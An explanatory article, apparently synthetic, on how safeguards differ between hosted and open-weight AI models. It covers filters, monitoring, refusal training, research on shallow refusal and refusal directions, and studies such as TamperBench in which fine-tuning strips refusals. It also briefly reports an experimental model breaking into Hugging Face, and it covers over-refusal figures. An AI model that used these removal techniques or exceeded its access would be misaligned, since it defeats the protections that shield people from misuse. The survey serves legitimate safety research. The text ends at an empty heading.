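# AI safeguards in open and closed systems: access control, fine-tuning and monitoring

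## Open and closed AI systems, and who controls each safeguard

AI safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI model from helping people do harm. Some are built into the model, such as training that teaches it to decline dangerous requests. Others are added around it, such as filters on inputs and outputs, checks on who is using the model, and records of what they ask. The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude usually combine several. How many safeguards still work after release depends on where the model runs. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let people use it over the internet, or publish it as a file that others run on machines the developer doesn't control.

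### Weights, training and hosting

A large language model is a huge collection of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune their own models before release, partly to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Other people can also fine-tune a model if they have access to its weights.

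Hosting a model means loading its weights onto a computer and using them to answer requests. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish local hosting, on one's own hardware, from managed hosting, where another organisation runs the machines. They use "self-hosting" to cover both local hardware and rented cloud computers. The hardware can be expensive. They estimate that the graphics processors for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta lets people download, cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, or $300,000 to run it at its original numerical precision. But a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1 runs on a personal computer.

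Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and can also change it. Nothing in the arithmetic requires the developer's permission.

### What "open" covers

A closed model's weights stay with the developer or its partners, and everyone else can use the model only through a hosted service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source". In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall describes this term as imprecise shorthand, because the models' developers don't usually publish the training data or code.

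The term "open source" is harder to apply to AI systems than to software. An open-source program comes with its source code, the form in which a programmer would edit it. The Open Source Initiative had to decide what the equivalent was for an AI system, and by its own account nobody had a clear answer. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself may stay private if the developer cannot share it, provided the developer describes it fully. A model released with only its weights is therefore open-weight but not open source under this definition.

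The missing data and code matter less for safeguards than the weights do, because a person who wants to run or fine-tune a model needs the weights but not the original training set. When a developer withholds the data, outsiders cannot check what went into the model, including whether the developer kept dangerous material out of it.

### Degrees of access

Developers have several options between keeping a model inside the laboratory and posting it on a public website. The idea of placing all these options on one scale comes from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. A staged release is a schedule for moving along the scale, and Solaiman treats fine-tuning as an extra that an API may offer. A slightly different list is more useful for tracking what happens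 to safeguards.

Internal use is at the closed end. Solaiman's examples were Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher, which only the companies' own staff could run. Internal use can also have safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring everything the model does inside the company, including its written reasoning. The next level is access for selected partners. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted organisations in June 2026, at the US government's request, and its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) promised general availability within weeks.

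Hosted chat gives the public little more than a text box. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. This allows more research and products, while the provider can still track users and limit how fast they send requests. A fine-tuning service goes further by letting customers supply examples for training the model, but the provider runs the training and keeps the altered weights on its servers. Downloadable weights are more open still. The most open are the systems Solaiman classes as fully open, such as EleutherAI's GPT-J, whose makers published all the components.

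The largest of these steps is the one to downloadable weights. Up to and including the fine-tuning service, every request runs on a computer that the developer or a partner controls. Once people can download the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Attempts to find a middle ground tend to fail. A developer can restrict who may download a model, but Solaiman judged this unreliable as a technical barrier because recipients can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

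A closed model stays closed only as long as its developer keeps the weights secure. A thief with a working copy would be in the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights.

Later work by Solaiman and Bommasani qualifies the scale by distinguishing a model's availability from its usability. Anyone may download Llama 3.1 405B, but few people can afford to run it at home. That cost is a real obstacle to casual misuse, but it is an unusual safeguard because the developer cannot strengthen it after release. It also weakens whenever computing gets cheaper or a company with the right hardware offers to run the model for others.

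### One request, two routes

When someone asks a hosted model for help writing malicious software, the request is tied to an account, and the provider may already have acted on that account's history. According to OpenAI's developer documentation for its cybersecurity safeguards, OpenAI can suspend a single suspicious user if the business building on its models tags each end user with an identifier. Without those tags, it may suspend the whole business.

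The next safeguard is the input filter, typically a classifier, which is a separate, smaller AI system that scores text as harmful or harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes other responses, such as adding instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stopping the reply.

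If the request gets through, the model may refuse it because of its training, but it does not always refuse when it should. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the models without their surrounding safeguards, on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. On violent wrongdoing, the flagship model avoided disallowed output in 93.4% of cases. The error rate would be far lower in ordinary traffic, but people determined to get disallowed output do not send typical requests, so providers add further safeguards in case the model fails to refuse.

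Behind them is the output filter, which checks the answer as the model produces it. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models OpenAI uses activation classifiers, which read the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer midway. It also scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe text in real time. (The stages overlap in practice, and not every conversation gets every check.)

Last, the exchange leaves a record. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions, then checks the summaries together for misuse that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. It can warn the account holder or close the account, and it can use what its investigators learn in the next version of the filters.

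When the same request goes to a downloaded copy, there is no account, because the person asking owns the machine. No input filter runs unless that person has installed one. The model as released may still refuse the request, but if it answers, nothing checks the answer and no record reaches the developer. OpenAI states on its help page for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it does not receive the data people send to copies they host themselves unless they choose to share it.

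Only one of the five stages is left, and the user can alter it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. However, someone who downloads the model and runs it unchanged will still encounter its refusals.

### Model-level and system-level safeguards

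The refusals still work after the download because they are in the weights. A safeguard in the weights is called model-level, and every copy of the model includes it. A system-level safeguard is one that the model's host runs around it, such as a filter, an identity check or a log. Roughly, a safeguard is model-level if it would still work after someone copied only the weights to an empty computer.

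Developers make much the same distinction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and after-the-fact detection. The company called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because others would build the models into many different systems. It told them they might need to recreate the protections in its own products.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* groups safeguards as model-based, scaffolding-based (external tools such as filters) or procedural. Its procedural group includes identity checks, which act on each user and so belong with the system-level safeguards here. It also includes audits and documentation, which inform the decision to release a model but don't affect individual requests. Activation classifiers are harder to classify because they use the model's internal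 activations, but we count them as system-level because the host runs them as an add-on and can leave them out.

| Safeguard | Level | Who runs it | Who can switch it off in a closed model | Who can switch it off in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Model | Nobody; it is part of the weights | The developer, by retraining; a fine-tuning customer may weaken it | Anyone with the weights, by further training |
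| Filtering of training data | Model | The developer, before training | No off switch; the developer would have to train in the missing knowledge | No off switch; the holder would have to supply the missing knowledge |
| Training meant to resist tampering | Model | Nobody; it is part of the weights | The developer | Anyone with the weights, at a cost that varies by method |
| Input and output filters, activation classifiers | System | The host | The host | The holder, who need never install them |
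| Identity checks and account bans | System | The host | The host | Nothing to switch off; there is no account |
| Logs and monitoring for misuse | System | The host | The host | The holder, who need not keep any |
| Limits on an agent's tools and files | System | Whoever builds the agent | Whoever builds the agent | Whoever builds the agent |

The closed column shows that, with a few exceptions, one company controls each safeguard. It does not show whether the safeguards are good, or even whether they are on. The company can loosen a filter as easily as tighten it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier and in August 2026 reported about 85% fewer biology-related diversions to the weaker model. Users with good reasons cannot turn a filter off themselves. Hall recounts that when an experimental OpenAI model broke into the platform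 Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model for the investigation after the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

Openness makes no difference in the last row. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, such as by running code or opening files. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to that software. A customer who builds an agent on a closed model through an API decides which files it can access, just as someone with a downloaded model does. The provider's filters still apply to the closed model's traffic.

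### Open weights behind a company's filters

Many people use open-weight models through a company's hosted version. That company has the same controls as the host of a closed model. It can require accounts, filter requests and answers, keep logs and ban users. It doesn't have to build the filters from scratch, because in October 2025 OpenAI released a classifier with downloadable weights (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*) that a host can use to check another model's requests and answers.

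Open-weight models are widely used through hosted services. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers reach hosted models, seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were Chinese-built and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites. The ranking counts only traffic through the marketplace, so it doesn't measure how much people run privately. To a user of a well-guarded hosted service, a request may seem to follow the same path as a request to a closed model.

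A closed model's developer decides which services may offer it. With an open-weight model, each host's filters cover only that host's service, and the developer has no technical means of making hosts install them. Someone banned by one careful host can open an account with a less careful one, or download the weights. A host may also be serving a version that somebody else has already altered. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across national borders, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for a harm.

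## What refusal training changes in a model

A model fresh from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two such models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The figures were 0% and 2.1% for their chat versions, which Meta and Google had trained to refuse.

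### How developers teach refusal

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on requests paired with the answers it should give, which makes those answers more probable. Most of the pairs are ordinary questions with helpful answers, and a few are harmful requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, yet the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic requests.

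Testing a model on harmless prompts is as important as testing it on harmful ones, because a model that refuses nearly everything will look very safe if it is tested only on harmful prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse harmful political requests. In the strongest configuration, its rate of unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its refusal rate on the harmless prompts in a standard test rose from 2% to 74%.

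Preference learning can correct some needless refusals. The developer supplies two answers to the same request, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the other. For a harmless request, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) explains, the better answer is helpful and the worse one is a needless refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested a model trained to refuse in Hausa. After training on hand-checked examples alone, the model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Preference learning cut that to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful prompt in the test.

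Reinforcement learning goes further, because the model writes its own answers and training rewards the ones that score well. OpenAI's Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward used for GPT-5 as

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A detailed answer to a dangerous request might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so it earns nothing. A curt refusal is safe but not very helpful, and might earn 0.2. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a legitimate alternative might earn 0.6. (These scores are illustrative.)

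OpenAI previously trained models to choose between full compliance and outright refusal, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Its o3 model answered a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. OpenAI's newer training reward scores the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In a controlled comparison on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, training with this reward made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety on openly malicious ones about the same.

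The choice of training method can involve a trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B in three ways. After training on example answers alone, 44.2% of a set of jailbreak attempts succeeded, and the model refused 36% of harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Preference learning cut successful jailbreaks to 3.4% but left wrongful refusals at 31.6%. Training on examples that included written reasoning cut wrongful refusals to 0.8%, but 38.6% of the jailbreaks still worked.

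### Unwilling and unable

All of these methods act on what the model says. None of them directly removes what it learned in pretraining. A model can therefore be unwilling to help with something without being unable to. An unwilling model has the relevant knowledge but produces a refusal. An unable model lacks the knowledge, so it would give a poor answer even if it complied. ("Unwilling" describes behaviour here, and implies nothing about what the model wants.)

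In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. They asked each question twice, once with the answer options and once without. The models refused a substantial share of the open questions and almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice answers were correct about as often on questions they usually refused in open form as on questions they never refused, so they still had the knowledge when they refused.

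In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied when a model's internal representation of moral content and its refusal mechanism develop, using OLMo-3, an open-weight model whose developer published copies from many stages of training. The moral representation formed during pretraining and persisted through all later training. The mechanism that triggers refusals was mostly new and only weakly resembled anything in the pretrained model. Disabling it cut the refusal rate on the test prompts from 25% to zero but hardly changed the model's moral judgments.

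Making a model unable to help with a dangerous task is harder than making it unwilling. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is difficult to remove later, which is why some developers try to filter dangerous material out of the data before training. Once someone else holds the weights, an unwilling model is easier to misuse than an unable one, because only its behaviour has to change.

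### The first few words

Refusal behaviour may be so easy to change because refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. Chat models use very few phrases to refuse. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to their harmful instructions. They then took the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had not been trained to refuse, and started each answer with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1% and 14.1% for Gemma. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins by declining to help seldom goes on to help.

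Training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time). This seems to have happened with the chat models. Their predictions differed most from those of the pretrained models at the start of an answer, and much less further in. If an answer had already begun harmfully, the chance of a harmful continuation rose from near zero to more than half.

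Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical account of why this happens. Training on example answers tries to minimise

loss = −Σ log p(next token | request and answer so far).

Suppose the pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word a probability of 0.9. The first word adds about 4.6 to the loss, while the later word adds only about 0.1, so the model has little left to learn from the later word. The proof assumes that the pretrained model becomes almost certain of each next token once a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in two Llama models and found that they rose steeply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the theorem.

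*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that control them receive more of the training signal. Both accounts apply to preference learning as well as example answers. Qi and colleagues also give a simpler reason. People who write example answers don't naturally start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse, so the model gets few examples of how to recover.

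More recent work suggests that this shallowness depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged order of training on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the staged training suppressed unsafe text about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference learning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before answering, which spreads the change from training across the whole assessment. Such methods also have more to build on than the shallow account implies. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones become clearer as an answer goes on, even though the model may keep writing.

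Deeper refusal training may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues found that a model could turn to harmful content even after refusing at length. They argue that training should teach a model to recover at any point in an answer.

### One direction, or several

The other leading explanation concerns the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A "direction" is a pattern across that list, which can be present strongly, weakly or not at all. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. In each, they found a single direction that largely controlled refusal.

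"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" identifies a direction in chat models' internal activations that is linked to refusal. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B was asked for three physical benefits of yoga and replied that the information could be dangerous. Editing the weights can make the removal permanent, with no further training and little effect on the model's other abilities, so refusal seems to depend on something small and fairly separate from the rest of the model.

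Later researchers have disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal independently, as well as regions, which they call cones, in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared different kinds of refusal, such as declining a harmful request and declining a question too vague to answer. Their directions were clearly different, but adding any of them made the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal. Removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in several other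 categories.

These findings make the geometry of refusal more complicated, but they give no reason to think refusal is harder to disable. If several directions can each switch refusal off, someone trying to disable it has more options.

There is better evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues in which some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still internally represented the request as harmful. Reblitz-Richardson's results fit this, though they varied by model. OLMo-3's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm and not on most of the moral content the model used in its judgments, while Llama's drew on broader moral content. The detailed causal test covered only OLMo-3, with 42 pairs of requests.

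Training can also change this structure. Nguyen and colleagues found that training with written reasoning spread the refusal signal more evenly across the layers of Llama and Qwen models, whereas the other two methods they tested concentrated it around the middle layers. None of the three methods spread out refusal while also preserving general ability and keeping refusal correctable with small adjustments.

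The two explanations may describe the same thing. Reblitz-Richardson located the refusal decision at the last token before the answer begins, and Qi and colleagues found the largest effects of training in the first tokens of the answer. A brief internal decision could produce the opening words, and ordinary text prediction could then supply the rest. This is an inference from separate experiments, but it would explain why such small changes to a model can undo so much refusal training.

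### Measuring the safety gap

If refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, a test of the released model can greatly understate what it could do without its safeguards. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, propose a way to measure the difference. They define effective dangerous capability as a model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests, and estimate it as

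effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the model's score on a hazardous-knowledge test, here WMDP. The compliance rate is measured on a separate set of openly harmful questions. The safety gap is the model's effective dangerous capability with safeguards removed, minus that capability with them in place.

Suppose a model scores 0.70 for accuracy and complies with 5% of harmful requests. Its effective dangerous capability is 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If someone removes the safeguards and compliance rises to 95%, it rises to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. The safety gap is the difference, 0.63, although the model has learned nothing new.

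Dombrowski and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI applied the measure to Llama 3 models of increasing size. The table gives the models' biology results before and after fine-tuning on a few dozen harmful examples. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Accuracy, before / after | Compliance rate, before / after | Effective dangerous capability, before / after | Safety gap |
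|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.02 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.70 | 0.02 / 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.73 | 0.00 / 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.78 | 0.15 / 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the models, as one would expect if the safeguards only made them refuse. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size, which is true across the whole range but not at every step. It narrows between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models because the larger one already answered 18% of the harmful questions as released. The capability left after the safeguards are removed rises with each increase in size. Greater knowledge explains only part of that rise, since the larger models also complied more often after fine-tuning.

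A small safety gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. The smallest Qwen 2.5 model complied with 74% of the harmful biology questions as released and 51% after the same fine-tuning, so its gap is negative. It had hardly any safeguard to remove, and the fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse.

The formula also leaves out the quality of the answers. Fine-tuning reduced the 8-billion model's score on harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70, so its answers to harmful questions may have got worse too. The largest model's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. When Dombrowski and colleagues instead removed the refusal direction from the 8-billion model, it complied with 98% of harmful biology questions and still scored 0.92 on trivia.

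Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is a rough proxy. Guessing among four options would score about 0.25, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would still appear to have some dangerous capability. Picking the right option is also easier than writing correct instructions. The compliance and accuracy scores come from different questions, so multiplying them assumes that a model is as accurate on the harmful requests as on the mostly benign test questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure will overestimate the danger if the model is less accurate on the harmful requests. A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be hazardous.

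Someone who gets a correct answer may still need materials, equipment and practical skill to carry out an attack, and the toolkit measures none of these. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards, and the main worry is highly motivated malicious actors. The safety gap is an estimate of how much more help such actors could get from a model by removing its safeguards, but not of how many there are or how likely they are to succeed.

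## Do refusals survive when others fine-tune a downloaded model?

Refusals often weaken when someone fine-tunes a downloaded model for a harmless purpose, and they have rarely survived when someone deliberately tried to remove them. The two cases need separate evidence. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to improve its medical answers may not notice that the model now refuses less. Someone who wants a model that refuses nothing can choose training examples for that purpose, test the result and try again.

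Accidental loss of refusals can also help malicious users who never fine-tune a model themselves. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that a well-meaning user may publish the altered model or offer it as a hosted service.

### Accidental loss

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data only, producing 138 versions. Three of their five datasets paired a wide variety of instructions or coding requests with helpful answers. The other two covered the narrow tasks of solving school maths problems and answering medical exam questions. They then gave every version 288 harmful requests and counted its refusals as weakened if its compliance rate was at least 10 percentage points above the original model's. Of the 138 versions, 84 met this threshold.

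They made 120 of the versions with light fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the compliance rates for those 120, with the number of versions in brackets.

| Model | As released | Versions with weakened refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% (9) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% (9) | 1.4–3.8% (6) |
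| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% (9) | 21.9–28.1% (6) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 18.1–23.6% (4) | 1.7–15.3% (11) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 11.8–47.6% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% (7) | 0.7–11.1% (8) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% (9) | 0.3–2.8% (6) |

Whether refusals weakened depended mostly on the training data. They weakened in 63 of the 72 light fine-tunes on instructions or coding requests, but in only 3 of the 48 on narrow tasks. All three exceptions were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths problems. One Llama version trained on general instructions began to answer a request about robbing a bank, which the original model and a version trained on maths both refused.

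A plausible reason is that the instruction data look more like harmful requests. The examples pair a request with an answer that starts helping at once. If refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer, training on helpful openings could be enough to weaken it. Maths problems have their own format, so training on them may carry over less.

Training all the weights weakened refusals more. Cao and colleagues trained two of the models this way on the instruction and coding data. Refusals weakened in all 18 resulting versions, which had compliance rates between 41% and 84%.

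Compliance also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Across three such runs for each combination of model and data, the gap between the highest and lowest compliance rates was typically 5 points, but in one case it was 26. A company that tests one fine-tuned model therefore can't assume that a retrained copy will refuse as reliably, even one trained on the same data.

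The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the request, it still sorted at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version. But slightly later, at the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for the others.

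This fits the earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separate. It also helps explain why models so often lose refusals by accident, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals without erasing what the model learned about harm. But the classifier shows only that the information is still in the model, which may not be using it.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) tested another possible explanation, that fine-tuning simply damages the model, by making random changes to a model's weights as large as those from fine-tuning. The random changes had no detectable effect on measured safety in Korean, while fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 14 points. In another test, fine-tuning made a model better at summarising news, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. A developer who checks only whether the model has improved at its intended task could miss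 this.

Published medical models show the same problem outside controlled experiments. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety in Japanese over several turns of conversation, compared two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The 8-billion-weight medical model scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for its original. The 32-billion-weight medical model scored 4.85, compared with 6.40 for its original.

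Medical fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their originals, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) present the strongest challenge to the claim that fine-tuning on harmless data generally makes models less safe by accident, in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 8 billion weights on harmless data, tracked them over five passes through the data, and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. Safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered. By the end, the two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe on average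 as when they started. For Qwen3-4B, 27% of answers were classed as harmful at the start, compared with 8.5% for the version that did best at maths.

These results conflict less with Cao and colleagues' than they seem to. Four of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' five datasets were narrow tasks with checkable answers, and Cao and colleagues found that such tasks mostly left refusals intact. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also counted harmful answers, whereas Cao and colleagues counted compliance. A model can respond to a harmful request without saying anything dangerous, and compliance rates were generally higher than rates of harmful answers. Longer training may also matter, though nobody has yet explained why safety would recover.

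Measurement errors can also make a fine-tuned model look more dangerous than it is. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one version of Qwen3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and a safety classifier marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Cao and colleagues put incoherent answers in a separate category, so this error is unlikely to explain their results. Results also depend on the choice of test questions. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

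### How TamperBench tests deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove refusals can try many fine-tuning settings, so a realistic test has to search for ones that work. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *TAMPERBENCH* to make such tests comparable. Earlier studies used different attacks, models and measures of harm, so a safeguard could look strong in one study mainly because the attack was weak.

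The main experiment covered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which had only been pretrained, and others were chat versions. Other researchers had trained five of the models, all versions of one Llama model, to resist tampering.

Each model faced nine kinds of tampering:

- Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, one light and one on all the weights.
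- Six were kinds of fine-tuning on harmful data.
- One disturbed the model's internal activity while it was running.

An automated search made 40 attempts with different settings for each combination of model and type of tampering, 7,560 in all.

After each attempt, the researchers gave the model harmful requests and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, an automated test. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The average score combines how often the model answered with how useful its answers looked, so an average of 0.85 doesn't mean that it answered 85% of the requests.

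The search then selected the attempt with the highest harmfulness score among those that lowered the model's general ability by no more than 10%. General ability here means the score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across subjects such as biology and engineering. The limit is relative to the model's starting score, so a model that started at 45% could fall no lower than 40.5%.

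Without the limit, the search can select a broken model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%, since the questions have ten options. Such a model may comply with every request and still be of little use to anyone planning an attack. Loosening the limit from 10% to 20% also raised harmfulness scores, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

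The limit makes a high score more meaningful, but it doesn't guarantee that a model has kept every useful ability. When tampering cut MMLU-Pro scores by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. This doesn't show that the other abilities survive whenever MMLU-Pro scores hold up.

There is some reason for doubt, because Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept their multiple-choice scores but gave worse answers to open-ended questions.

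### What tampering did to the models

All 21 models had worst-case harmfulness scores above 0.74, even with the limit on how much ability a model could lose. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The worst case is the best result an attacker got from any of the nine kinds of tampering. With about 360 attempts per model, luck probably raised some of the top scores. But averages across the malicious kinds were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85 for the same group of models. The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning also had similar mean scores across all the models, from 0.76 to 0.84. An attacker would therefore not have needed to pick the right kind, though each of these figures still depends on a search through 40 settings.

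The result means less for the base models, because they had little refusal training to remove and could have scored low before tampering just by answering badly. Mistral-7B's base version scored 0.31 before tampering, and Hossain and colleagues found many incoherent answers in the sample they read. After tampering, it answered harmful requests directly and coherently. Fine-tuning a model like this mainly teaches it to answer questions.

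The chat version of Mistral-7B scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it and 0.90 afterwards, among the highest of all the models. A high score after tampering shows that a model can be made to give harmful-looking answers, but how much of its safeguard was lost depends on how well it refused before.

Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness scores, with little loss of ability, but by much less than malicious fine-tuning. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the average score was 0.35 after the two harmless kinds and 0.85 after the malicious kinds. Even 0.35 may overstate how harmful models usually become by accident, because the search picked the most harmful result from 40 attempts, whereas a company fine-tuning a model for customer service would pick the version that handled customer service best.

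### Llama 3 and Qwen3

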